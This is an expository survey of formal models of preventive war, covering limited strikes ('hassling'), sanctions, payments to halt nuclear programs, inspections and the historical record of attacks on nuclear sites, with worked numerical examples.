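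In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) gave that name to low-level conflict that weakens a rising state without a full war. D uses limited force to shrink the coming power shift until the two states can bargain again. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, extend the term to sanctions and cyberattacks. By their definition, Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor was hassling because the Syrian government survived and could have tried again, while the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a war because it removed the government.

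Many scholars and officials regard such operations as dangerous because a mistake could set off a larger war, but Schram argues that they can also prevent one. In the running example, D's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.55, and D would rather fight than accept that. Suppose D can instead carry out one strike that permanently stops the fall at 0.85, at a one-time cost of 0.1 to D and 0.05 to R.

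After the strike, R can offer D the whole benefit today and 0.86 in every later period, which is worth 8.74 to D, or 8.64 after subtracting the cost of the strike.

| Outcome | Total value to D | Total value to R |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Peace without a strike | 6.04 | 3.96 |
| One strike, then peace | 8.64 | 1.21 |

R would most like to be left alone, but D would go to war before allowing that. The strike leaves both states better off than a war would, because it wastes 0.15 instead of 0.6. D only has to limit R's rise enough to bring the fall in its own chances below the level of about 0.08 that would make war worthwhile. Schram calls this kind of limited conflict hassling and compares it to a steam valve.

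But the gain is so small that a slight risk of disaster would cancel it. If the strike had even a 1.7 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe in which D lost everything, D would do better to fight the planned war, provided that the war carried no such risk. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* has since modeled conventional fighting that can escalate by accident into a nuclear exchange, a possibility the hassling models leave out.

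Schram's three historical cases are the Syrian strike, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Two of the three ended in full-scale war, in Iraq in 2003 and in Ukraine in 2022, a year after the article appeared. These outcomes don't refute the argument, since hassling may have delayed both wars for years, but they suggest that hassling often fails to remove the attacker's motive permanently.

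### When the rival rebuilds

The strike in the example works forever. If D had to repeat it in every period, striking would be worthwhile only if each strike cost D at most 0.024, about half of what war costs it per period. The limit would be lower if the campaign also hurt R, because R could then gain by fighting to end it.

*Mowing the grass* (Gibilisco 2023) studies what happens when the target keeps rebuilding. The title refers to a cycle in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in which Israel attacks an armed group to destroy its capacity, has a period of quiet while the group recovers, and then attacks again. If both sides foresee this cycle, it is puzzling that the group rebuilds capacity it expects to lose and that the government spends resources destroying capacity it expects the group to rebuild.

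In Gibilisco's game, the group decides in each period whether to build up its capacity. The government sees the result and decides whether to attack. Capacity lasts until an attack destroys it. If neither side can afford to act in every period, the game has three stable outcomes:

- The group never builds, because the government would always attack.
- The group always builds and the government never attacks, because an attack would buy no quiet.
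- Each side acts some of the time, unpredictably, which produces the cycle.

In the cycle, each side acts just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and not acting, which produces some counterintuitive results. If attacking becomes more expensive, the government will keep attacking only if each attack brings a longer period of quiet, so in equilibrium the group rebuilds less often. If building becomes more expensive, the group will keep building only if attacks become rarer, so the government attacks less and strong groups become more common.

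The same thing happens in Debs and Monteiro's game of hidden programs. With the earlier numbers (a program costing 0.1 and a 50 percent chance of detection), R gets a weapon 10 percent of the time. If sabotage or export controls raise the cost to 0.12, R arms as often as before, but when D finds nothing, it attacks only 24 percent of the time, down from 37 percent. R then gets a weapon 12 percent of the time. Making a program more expensive can thus be worse than doing nothing, unless the cost rises above 0.16, the point at which R gives up.

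Gibilisco fitted the model to data on rockets fired from Gaza. Changing the Israeli government's incentives made little difference to the long-run pattern. Changing the armed groups' incentives to build led to either more periods of high capacity or more Israeli attacks. A state seeking nuclear weapons differs from these groups because D can't count on another chance to cut the program back once R has finished a bomb.

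### Why better tools can backfire

R also decides how fast to rise, and it takes D's ability to hassle into account. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, a draft of an article published in 2022, models this choice. In the game of hidden programs D could not see what R was doing. Here D sees R's investment, but R doesn't know how good D is at hassling. The game has three steps:

1. R chooses how much to invest. An investment of t would raise its chance of winning a war by t.
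2. D goes to war at the old odds, or hassles at a level h, which may be zero.
3. If there is no war, R's chance rises by only t − h, and D offers R just what R could get by fighting.

Hassling costs D h²/F, where F measures its skill, so doubling the effort costs four times as much. D's best choice is h = F/2, which saves it F/2 in concessions and costs it F/4. D therefore prefers hassling to war as long as

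**t ≤ cD + cR + F/4.**

A skilled D tolerates more growth than an unskilled one, because it can undo more of it afterwards. If R knew F, it would invest exactly up to the limit of what D tolerates, and there would never be a war. But R knows only part of F, because it can see D's aircraft and past operations but not D's secret capabilities or how willing D is to use them.

Suppose D is either skilled or unskilled, and let q be the chance that it is unskilled. R can invest up to the unskilled limit, which is always safe, or up to the skilled limit, which means war if D turns out to be unskilled. It plays safe if

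**(1 − q)(F_skilled − F_unskilled)/4 ≤ q(cD + cR − F_unskilled/4).**

The left side is what R gains by pushing further against a skilled D, and the right side is what R loses by ending up in a war with an unskilled D.

In one of Schram's examples, the two states are equally strong, war costs D 0.1 and R 0.4, and D has a 20 percent chance of being unskilled. D then publicly acquires better tools, which help a skilled D (F rises from 0.7 to 1.3) much more than an unskilled D (from 0.5 to 0.6).

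| | Old tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that an unskilled D tolerates | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Growth that a skilled D tolerates | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Growth that R attempts | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20% |
| R's expected payoff | 0.395 | 0.24 |
| Payoff of an unskilled D | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Payoff of a skilled D | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Schram calls this emboldening. R knows the odds. Aiming higher against a skilled D would have gained R only 0.05 with the old tools, but it gains 0.175 with the better ones, enough for R to accept a one in five chance of war. R is still worse off than before, because a skilled D now undoes most of its investment. A skilled D also loses, because it used to benefit from R's caution.

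Better tools can hurt D even without a war, by making its response predictable. In another example, the two types are equally likely, and the new tools help the unskilled type more, so the types become more alike. R raises its investment from 0.625 to 0.7, knowing that either type will respond by hassling. A skilled D's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475, because it gains less by letting R think it might go to war. Schram sees this pattern in the proxy wars of the Cold War. The Soviet Union could expect the United States to respond to a move into Afghanistan by helping rebels, not by attacking.

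Schram proves that within the model these are the only two ways better tools leave D worse off. Other improvements help. Secret improvements never hurt D, and neither do tools that also make D better at full-scale war, because R then has to leave D at least its improved war payoff. Better tools can also lead R to stop gambling. And if R had to pay for its program, D might deter R from starting if it could destroy the program at almost no cost.

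Schram applies the idea of emboldening to Iraq. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Iraq had turned inspectors away. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he worried more about exposing its weaknesses to Iran. Support for his account comes from a recorded meeting in which an adviser told him that the Americans would use air strikes instead of sending troops. Schram suggests that if the United States had been worse at limited strikes, Saddam would have had more reason to fear an invasion and might have let the inspectors in.

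The model explains Saddam's years of refusing inspectors better than it explains the war. In the model, R makes one irreversible choice, but Saddam had let the inspectors return before the invasion. The model also fits only if keeping inspectors out counts as an investment in future strength, because Iraq had no weapons program to invest in.

Whether a stronger D is more or less likely to fight depends on what makes it strong. In models that allow only war or peace, a state that privately knows it would do well in a war is always at least as likely to fight as a weaker one, and does at least as well. Kenkel and Schram show that neither result has to hold once hassling is possible, whatever procedure the states use to negotiate. In their first example, the weaker type gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from hassling, so it fights. The stronger type gets 0.2 from war and 0.3 from hassling, so it hassles.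 The source of its strength, perhaps a secret cyber capability, helps it more in a limited attack than in a war.

In the second example, the stronger type fights because it gets 0.4 from war and only 0.3 from hassling. The weaker type gets 0.2 from war and 0.5 from hassling, so it hassles. The stronger type might be a leader who expects a war, but not a small raid, to rally voters. It ends up with less than the weaker type.

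### Learning what the rising state wants

D may know how strong R will be but not what R will want. If R's aims are compatible with D's, R's rise is no reason for war. But a hostile R has good reason to behave well while it is still weak, so D may learn very little from good behavior.

*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) argues that D can solve this problem by containing R to a limited extent. Suppose a hostile R gives up 0.2 by cooperating now but gains 0.3 later, in present value, if D lets it grow undisturbed. It will cooperate, just as a friendly R would. If D instead limits R's growth somewhat even while R cooperates, cutting the later gain to 0.15, a hostile R does better to take the 0.2 now, which reveals that it is hostile. A friendly R has no use for the 0.2 and keeps cooperating. D can therefore infer from cooperation that R is friendly, and has no need to attack.

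In Yoder's model this holds even for large power shifts, and preventive war is rational only if D knows that the two states' goals conflict. The models in the earlier sections fall under that exception, because both states want more of the same benefit and both know it. When D hedges, it also contains states that mean it no harm, so some rivalry arises between states whose goals do not conflict.

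Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper, combines the two lines of work. R knows how closely its aims match D's and chooses how much to challenge D, which determines how much power will shift. D can respond with anything from inaction through hassling to war. The paper finds that the availability of limited responses rules out war and lets R show good intentions by holding back. D can gain from R's freedom to challenge it, presumably because restraint is stronger evidence of good intentions when R could have acted otherwise.

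They conclude, contrary to much of the literature, that rising states with no hostile intent should not often be the victims of mistaken preventive wars. This seems to contradict Schram's earlier finding that better hassling tools can cause a war. The models differ in who lacks information. In the earlier model, R has to guess how much growth D will tolerate, while in the later one, D has to guess what R wants. A real government may face both problems at once, which neither model covers.

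### Spoiling the prize

Hassling can also keep the peace without weakening R. In *Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021), both states can carry on low-level violence that would continue even after one of them won a war, as guerrilla fighting may go on after a government falls. They can end it only by agreement. The violence wastes a small share ε of the benefit in peacetime but destroys much more in a war, leaving the winner only a share w of what it fought for.

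Let CD and CR be the one-time costs of war, 0.5 and 0.1 in the example. If the expected damage is the same in every period, R can buy D off when

**wp/(1 − δ) − δp'/(1 − δ) − CD − δCR ≤ 1 − ε.**

The left side is what R has to hand over today, and the right side is all it has. Without the violence, w is 1 and R would have to hand over 3.46, which is more than it has. If the violence would ruin 30 percent of the prize and wastes 2 percent of it in peacetime, R has to hand over only 0.76 and has 0.98, so the two states stay at peace.

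D gets only 5.8 from this peace, compared with the 8.5 it would have got from a war over an undamaged prize, while R's total rises from 0.9 to 4.18. D accepts because it can't end the violence alone. In Schram's model D uses hassling to hold R back, but here hassling mostly protects R.

Liu predicts that preventive war is less likely where low-level violence would do more damage to the spoils, and that the violence will stop once the power shift is over, because it no longer serves a purpose. But Liu notes that violence that is a heavy burden in peacetime and would hardly harm the spoils can make war more attractive. The argument fits wars of conquest better than attacks on weapons programs, since a state that only wants to destroy a reactor doesn't expect any spoils.

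### Sanctions

McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that a state may use sanctions as a form of military containment, to smooth out a power shift that would otherwise lead to preventive war. People usually judge sanctions by a different standard, whether the target changes its policy. In McCormack and Pascoe's model, sanctions hurt both economies and move military power toward the state that imposes them.

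Sanctions therefore can't be judged by comparing the situation before and after. They may have succeeded even if D is weaker than it was five years ago, because without them D might have been weaker still or at war. The same reasoning makes failure hard to prove. Governments tend to impose sanctions where trouble is already likely, and Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, identify selection problems of this kind as the main obstacle to measuring what sanctions achieve.

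According to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the article, moderate sanctions sharply reduced the chance of war in the model, while very weak or very severe ones could raise it. Weak sanctions barely reduce the power shift, which explains why they fail to prevent war but not why they would make it more likely. Severe sanctions can push the target to arm faster or to attack before the sanctions take effect.

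If sanctions will weaken R, then R is the declining state and may attack for the same reason D does in the basic model. In the running example R has little to lose, since it would win a war only one time in ten. But if the two states were equally strong and everything else stayed the same, R would attack rather than let sanctions cut its chance of winning from 0.5 to below about 0.38.

The Digest's main example is Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's forces depended on Western equipment, and when suppliers cut them off, they had to use poor replacement parts. By the end of the war, 12 of Iran's 500 helicopters still worked, and it had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war. The case shows that an embargo can weaken an army that relies on imports, though wartime losses must account for some of the decline. It is weaker evidence that sanctions prevent wars,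 because Iran was fighting one throughout.

Sanctions also change the cost of war. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, combine a model of diplomacy and war with one of international trade. They estimate that when Ukraine reduced its trade with Russia after 2014, it became less exposed to the economic damage of a war, but war also became more likely. States that trade less have less to lose by fighting. In the running example, if sanctions cut the expected fall in D's chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.07, just under the threshold for war, D does not attack. But if the lost trade also lowers D's cost of war from 0.05 to 0.04, the threshold drops to 0.066 and D attacks.

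### What decides whether a tactic calms or inflames

In these models, each tactic can reduce the danger or increase it, depending on conditions that a government can partly check in advance.

| Tactic | Calms when | Inflames when |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | it slows the program enough for D to live with it, and D can afford to repeat it | R responds by burying or hiding the program, so D has less time to act |
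| Limited strikes | one strike removes most of the power shift, R cannot soon rebuild, and R knows how much growth D will accept | R has to guess D's limit and finds the gamble worth taking, or the fighting escalates by accident |
| Limited containment | D is unsure what R wants, and contains R even while it cooperates | R has no hostile aims but meets rivalry anyway |
| Sanctions | they shrink the power shift by more than they lower the threshold for war | R expects to lose so much strength that it attacks first, or the lost trade makes war cheap |

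One tactic often changes several terms of the model at once, such as the cost of a program and the chance of detecting it. Suppose that D has bombed R's program and R is deciding whether to rebuild in secret. Under Debs and Monteiro's condition, R will not try if its expected gain, (1 − s)δΔ, is no greater than the cost, m. If inspectors would catch a new program 70 percent of the time, R's expected gain would be 0.0945. Rebuilding at a cost of 0.1 would not be worthwhile. But if the bombing raised the cost to 0.15 and also led R to expel the inspectors, and the chance of detection fell to 50 percent, the expected gain would be 0.158 and R would rebuild.

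## Deals that pay a state to stop its program

In the example of a bombed program, R rebuilt in secret because it expected to gain 0.158 and spend only 0.15. D could have offered to pay R the difference. William Spaniel's model in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) shows that such deals can work, even though R might take the payments and build anyway, and D might stop paying once the program was gone. In the acknowledgments, Spaniel recalls watching President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear program. He originally set out to prove that power politics would doom any such deal.

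### When D has to pay and when it does not

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models two states, R and D, that bargain over many periods. R can build a weapon at cost m, which shifts power toward R, and D can attack to stop it. The model has three possible outcomes. If D would attack, R doesn't build and D concedes nothing. The same happens if the weapon would cost more than R would gain from it. If R would gain by building and D would rather allow this than fight, D offers concessions and R accepts them at once.

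The first outcome resembles the case in Debs and Monteiro's game where R never starts an open program. In the running example, a weapon would give R 0.35 more in every period from the next one on, which is worth 3.15 today. Building it costs 0.9, so only the threat of attack stops R. If the weapon cost more than 3.15, R wouldn't want it even if D couldn't attack.

Now suppose that war would cost D 0.35 per period instead of 0.05, perhaps because R could shell an ally's capital. War is then worth only 5.5 to D, less than the 6.04 it can get by letting R build, so D has to pay or accept an armed R. R sticks to a deal that gives it a share y in every period if

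**y ≥ 1 − p' − cR − m(1 − δ)/δ.**

The right side is the 0.44 that an armed R could demand, minus the cost of the weapon spread over the periods in which R would benefit from it. With m = 0.9, the right side equals 0.34.

| Outcome | Total value to D | Total value to R |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| D pays nothing and R builds | 6.04 | 3.06 |
| D gives R 0.34 in every period | 6.6 | 3.4 |

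The deal saves the 0.9 that R would have spent on the weapon, and the two states share the saving. Neither has to trust the other, because neither would gain by cheating. If D stopped paying, it would keep the whole benefit for one period, but R would then start building and D would end up with 6.04 instead of 6.6. If R took this period's payment and built anyway, it would get 3.4, the same as under the deal.

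R's leverage comes from a weapon that it never builds. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) concludes from this that R can lose if the weapon becomes too cheap. R would then have so much to gain from building that D would threaten to attack instead of paying. R does best when it could bear the cost of building but would rather avoid it. In the example, D wouldn't make that threat. If m fell to 0.45, D would raise its payment to 0.39, because it would still rather pay than fight such a costly war. A cheaper weapon can hurt R when D is close to preferring war.

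### Payments that D will not keep making

R has leverage only as long as it can build a weapon, as Spaniel pointed out in a talk at Stanford, *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016). If R expects to lose that ability, it also expects D to stop paying, even if D sincerely promises to continue. A deal that requires R to dismantle everything for good has the same problem, so R might reasonably ask for payment in advance or insist on keeping some equipment.

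The same thing happens if D's threat of war is about to become credible. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, applies this to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. The United States was too exhausted by the Second World War to start another war straight away, but Moscow feared it might later.

In the example, suppose that a war would cost D 0.35 per period if it began today but only 0.05 if it began next period. From next period on, D could deter R without paying it to stop, and R would get 0.09 per period, worth 0.81 today. Even if D gave R the whole benefit today, R would get only 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 in total, less than the 3.06 it gets by building now, so no offer D could make today would be enough.

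### Why deals come early or late

The earlier model by Bas and Coe, in which D watches the program and decides when to strike, had no deals. They added deals in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) and found that one is possible only if the two states would otherwise end up in costly conflict. In Spaniel's theory, deals work even when D would never attack. The two results are compatible because in both theories a deal has to save something. Spaniel's deals save the cost of the weapon. In the early version of Bas and Coe's theory in Coe's dissertation, R's program is free, so war is the only waste a deal can prevent.

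Suppose R's program is in the second stage and has a 5 percent chance of success in each period. D would not attack, since its threshold for attacking is 5.7 percent. Tolerating the program is worth 8.63 to D, and the program is worth 1.37 to R. These add up to the full 10, so D can't offer R more than 1.37 without doing worse than it would with no deal.

If D would attack, a deal saves the 0.06 per period that war would waste. D can offer R all of this on top of the 0.09 it would expect from fighting, and can take it away if it catches R cheating. With τ for the chance that D detects a period of secret work, R complies if

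**[λ + τ(1 − λ)](cD + cR) ≥ λΔ.**

The left side is the reward R stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its work succeeds or is detected. The right side is R's temptation to work on a weapon, which is the power shift multiplied by the chance that a period of work produces one.

| Chance that R finishes a weapon in a period (λ) | Detection rate that a deal requires |
|---|---|
| 5% | no deal, because D would not attack |
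| 6.25% (running example) | 32% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 15% | 85% |
| 20% | no deal, even with perfect detection |

A deal requires a program dangerous enough for D to threaten war, but not so close to success that the other state would rather finish it than accept any reward D is willing to offer.

This is the late deal. In an early deal, D can't credibly threaten to attack, because it believes the program is rudimentary. Bas and Coe expect sanctions to enforce early deals and immediate conflict to enforce late ones. Between these stages, R may be too far along for sanctions to deter it but not far enough along for D to attack.

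A rough calculation with the running example shows how that gap can arise. Suppose that D offers R 0.15 per period, the most it would give in a late deal, and detects cheating half the time. A weapon would be worth 2.9 more to R than the deal. An attack would lower R's payoff by 0.6. Assume that sanctions would lower it by 0.1.

| Program | Chance of a weapon per period of cheating | Expected gain from cheating | Worst credible punishment | Expected loss from cheating | Does R comply? |
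|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 0.03 | sanctions | 0.05 | yes |
| In between | 4% | 0.12 | sanctions | 0.05 | no |
| Late | 6.25% | 0.18 | attack | 0.28 | yes |

### Why R may refuse the early deal

A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, even though a harsher threat backs it, because R is closer to a weapon and has more to gain by cheating. R may therefore turn down an early deal and keep working on its program until D offers the better one. Coe suggests that some states might pursue nuclear weapons mainly to get a better deal for stopping.

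In the running example, with a 50 percent detection rate, a late deal has to give R about 0.13 per period, or 1.31 in total. If D always learns when R reaches the second stage and then attacks, continuing the program is worth about 0.9 to R today. If D offers the late deal instead, continuing is worth 1.18. An early deal of 0.10 per period, worth 1.0 in total, would therefore satisfy R only if R expected D to attack.

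D can't solve this by offering more at the start. If both states expect a late deal to prevent the war, D expects 8.82 from waiting and R expects 1.18. These add up to 10, so an early deal would save nothing. To get an early deal, D would have to convince R that D would never offer a late one, even though both states would prefer a deal to war once R reached the second stage.

Bas and Coe report that the historical record of deals over nuclear programs supports their predictions. Few states have had such programs, so the record is small, and it is hard to tell from it whether a state that refused an early offer was waiting for a better one or simply wanted the bomb.

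### What delaying a program does to a deal

Slowing a program can make a deal easier. If sabotage cuts λ from 10 to 6.25 percent, the detection rate that a late deal requires falls from 54 to 32 percent. But if it cuts λ to 5 percent, no deal is possible, because D is no longer willing to attack and so has no threat to enforce one. Sabotage can also keep a program in the stage where neither sanctions nor an attack would deter cheating, which delays a late deal or prevents it.

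Other measures that seem to strengthen D can have the same effect. Missile defenses good enough to make D tolerate the program would make a deal impossible. A lower cost of war helps if it makes D willing to attack when it was not before, but if D was already willing, it reduces what a deal saves. Cutting D's cost of war from 0.05 to 0.03 raises the required detection rate from 32 to 52 percent.

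In Spaniel's model, doubling the cost of the weapon, m, from 0.9 to 1.8 lowers what D has to pay R from 0.34 to 0.24 per period. But if R expects a campaign to end its program for good, it has a reason to hurry, since D's payments would end too.

Delay may also help because, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), outside pressure or technical problems can force even a determined government to negotiate. This can't happen in Bas and Coe's model, because R never gives up. But the Carnegie Endowment regards such deals as tactical. The government may want to avoid an attack, escape sanctions or protect its facilities, and it may restart its program when conditions improve.

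### Why R may refuse to be watched

All these deals depend on D noticing if R cheats. Benson and Wen's *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012) finds that D may pay more when inspectors can verify that R is keeping its side of the bargain, because D is less likely to waste its money. R therefore seems to have a strong reason to let inspectors in. Debs and Monteiro showed that war over a weapons program requires that R be able to hide it, but R could often choose not to hide it.

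Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors have to go inside a military base to check that it contains no banned weapons, and may learn how to attack it in the process. A deal therefore has to make R's activities visible enough that D would catch R cheating, without revealing so much that D would rather attack than keep paying.

Their condition for a deal without inspectors extends the one above to include the cost of R's program. In the running example, if each period of secret work costs R 0.1, D needs to detect only about 12 percent of cheating instead of 32 percent. If D's own intelligence can't detect that much, a deal requires R to admit inspectors.

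R can always expel the inspectors and start work. It then has a 6.25 percent chance of finishing a weapon before D attacks, which makes this option worth the equivalent of 0.112 per period. A deal has to give R at least that much and D at least what it could get by attacking while the inspectors are still there. If the inspectors' findings would raise D's chance of winning from 0.90 to 0.93, D needs 0.88, and 0.88 + 0.112 is just under 1, so a deal is possible. If they would raise it to 0.94, D needs 0.89, and the two shares add up to more than 1, so no deal is possible.

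Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave D no military advantage, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was for R to cheat, because R could let D inspect as much as it needed without losing anything. Hidden arming therefore causes war only because D can't promise not to use what it learns for military advantage. This is an example of what *The art of coercion* (Pauly 2025) calls the assurance dilemma, in which a state has little reason to give in to a threat if it thinks it will suffer anyway.

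How much inspections reveal about a state depends on what has to be inspected. Plants that make bomb material are large, few and slow, but turning the material into a weapon takes little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases to detect it. Coe and Vaynman also expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, which are hard to tell from civilian technology. Agreements to pace AI may face the same difficulty. Inspections also reveal less in a country where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the government than in one where the army runs everything.

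Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, and Britain refused because inspectors might expose British weaknesses. The great powers did limit construction of their largest warships, which spies could count without permission. This is another reason the Washington treaty of 1922 dealt with battleships. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

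Iraq is their clearest case. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and investigators found parts of what remained only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. The United States therefore needed intrusive inspections, but Saddam believed it would use them to organize his overthrow, which it was trying to bring about. He obstructed the inspections although he had nothing left to hide, so he could never prove that he had disarmed.

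Lake thought Saddam was trying to deter Iran and the Shia majority, while Schram thought he did not fear an invasion enough. All three explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. If Saddam mainly feared a coup, threatening him more would not have helped, and Washington would have had to give up trying to overthrow him.

### Deals that end on a fixed date

Real agreements often have an end date, as several limits in the 2015 deal with Iran did. In these models, a fixed end date is a serious problem because R complies for the value of future payments.

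Suppose that D and R agree on a late deal for ten periods, and both expect to have no deal afterwards. In the tenth period, R has no further payments to lose, so it resumes work even if D is sure to notice. D expects this and attacks at the start of the tenth period, because attacking is worth slightly more to it than waiting while R works on a weapon. The ninth period is then the last one in which the deal could operate, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier period, and the deal never starts. In Spaniel's example, a deal with a fixed end also unravels, but R builds and D does not attack.

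Suppose instead that the deal physically prevents R from working on its program until the deal ends, for instance because R ships its equipment abroad. D can then wait safely, but when the deal ends, D has the same reason to attack as it had at the start. The deal only postpones the war, as sabotage does when the weapon has a known arrival date.

An end date does less harm if both states expect to renew the deal, because R then always has something to lose. A constant risk of collapse also does less harm than a fixed end date. Suppose a deal has some chance of collapsing in each period, perhaps because a new government rejects it, and D attacks if it collapses. The figures come from applying Bas and Coe's condition to the running example's numbers.

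| Chance per period that the deal collapses | Detection rate that the deal requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 15% or more | no deal, even with perfect detection |

With these numbers, a deal that both states expect to last about ten periods needs more than twice as much monitoring as a permanent one. Better inspections can make up for only a little doubt about whether a deal will last, and inspections that thorough may reveal more than R is willing to show.

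## What the historical record shows

Attacks on nuclear programs are rare, so there are few cases for testing these models. Writing before the strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann found that states had targeted nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of those attacks came during wars already under way, such as the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, and only a handful took place outside such wars.

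Governments have also come close to attacking nuclear programs but held back. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but Washington did not take up the idea. Kennedy administration officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's program. William Perry, US defense secretary during the 1994 crisis with North Korea, later recalled that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

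### Which programs states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It counts an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized a strike that never happened, asked another country to join a strike, or argued for one in private.

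They found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the rival might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. States were more likely to believe this if they had a history of violent conflict with the rival or if the rival had an authoritarian government. No democracy without nuclear weapons was struck, although Australia, Britain, France and India all built the bomb or considered building it.

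The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is fairly clearly positive but its size is uncertain. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Fox and colleagues reproduced these figures in 2020 using the original data and code. This makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't test the choices about which cases to count.

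The finding fits the bargaining models only in part. In those models, a nuclear-armed R never attacks D, and D fights to avoid worse terms. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, gave a different reason for the 1981 raid on Iraq. Without the raid, he said, "another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people". A model can include this fear as an extra loss to D once R has the bomb, which makes D attack sooner. But the size of that loss depends on what D thinks of R, which the shift from p to p' does not measure.

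Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This is harder to reconcile with the models, where a small change in the cost of war can determine whether and when D attacks. Fuhrmann's own cases suggest that leaders do weigh these consequences. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military cost, and Indian officials feared that the world would condemn a strike on Kahuta. President Bush turned down Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because an unannounced attack would cause "severe blowback". Leaders who are sure that an attack would be ruinous may also never discuss one, so their cases would be missing from the data.

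### Does the attack come when the weapon is close?

Fuhrmann and Kreps mostly explain which programs are in danger. Bas and Coe's model also predicts when an attack will come. D should leave an early program alone and attack once it knows or suspects that the program has reached the second stage. To test this, Bas and Coe needed to know how far along attackers thought a program was at the time, so they combined Fuhrmann and Kreps's list of attacks with US intelligence estimates that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had compiled.

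A program counted as nearing success if the low end of the estimate's most likely range was four years or less, so an estimate of three to seven years counted and one of five to seven years did not. According to Chicago Policy Review, preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of the peacetime cases in which a program was nearing success and in 1.9 percent of the others. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when a program was nearing success.

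If each case is one year of one program, a program that spends four years near success has about a 22 percent chance of being attacked, compared with 7 percent for one that stays further away. This large gap is based on few attacks. If the 219 cases that Chicago Policy Review mentions are the whole data set, the two rates imply between 4 and 13 attacks, and recoding two or three of them could change the ratio a lot. The finding about when governments seriously consider attacking is probably firmer, because they have considered more attacks than they have carried out.

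The test supports the idea that progress matters, but it is a weak check on the model's rule for when D attacks. In the model, if D knows that the program is in the second stage, it attacks at once unless war would do it more harm than good, in which case it never attacks. About 94 percent of the near-success cases passed without an attack. Most potential attackers could have thought that war would do them more harm than good, or the estimates could have been too vague to count as proof. The model allows for both, so almost any low rate of attack would be consistent with it. The correlation could also arise because officials who already want to attack may press analysts for alarming estimates.

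### What counts as a case

Bas and Coe count a new episode whenever a program had to start again from the first stage. Iraq has three episodes, separated by Israel's strike in 1981 and the Gulf War in 1991. Iran also has three up to the 2000s, separated by the 1979 revolution and Iraq's last successful strike on the Bushehr reactor in 1988. For North Korea, a new episode begins after its 1994 agreement with the United States. One of their tests uses 22 episodes and leaves out the American and British programs, which no other state was in a position to attack.

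Several other choices required judgment:

| Choice | Bas and Coe's reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that Iraq would have built a bomb if the Gulf War had not happened | The nuclear program did not cause that war | The outcome is a guess about events that never took place |
| Leave out the US and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 | They were meant to punish Iraq, and the sites were inactive | The stated aim in 1998 was to degrade Iraq's weapons programs |
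| Assume that governments seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2003 and 2005 | It seems likely, though the records are still secret | Nobody can check it yet |
| Infer that Israel thought Pakistan was close in 1979, and that the Soviet Union thought South Africa was close after 1976 | Only US estimates are available, so they rely on Fuhrmann and Kreps's case notes | The notes cover these cases because officials discussed an attack, so the estimate and the outcome are not independent |

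Bas and Coe report that their results do not change in substance if they drop the assumed cases after 2000, or if they drop six programs that perhaps no state would ever have found worth attacking, including those of Australia, Argentina and Brazil.

Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are the two best-known attacks of the kind the model describes, but both are evidence against it, because Bas and Coe code the two programs as still in the first stage. Fuhrmann's account suggests that Israel struck early because each country had one main facility, and destroying it could set back the whole program. Iran, by contrast, later had at least six important sites.

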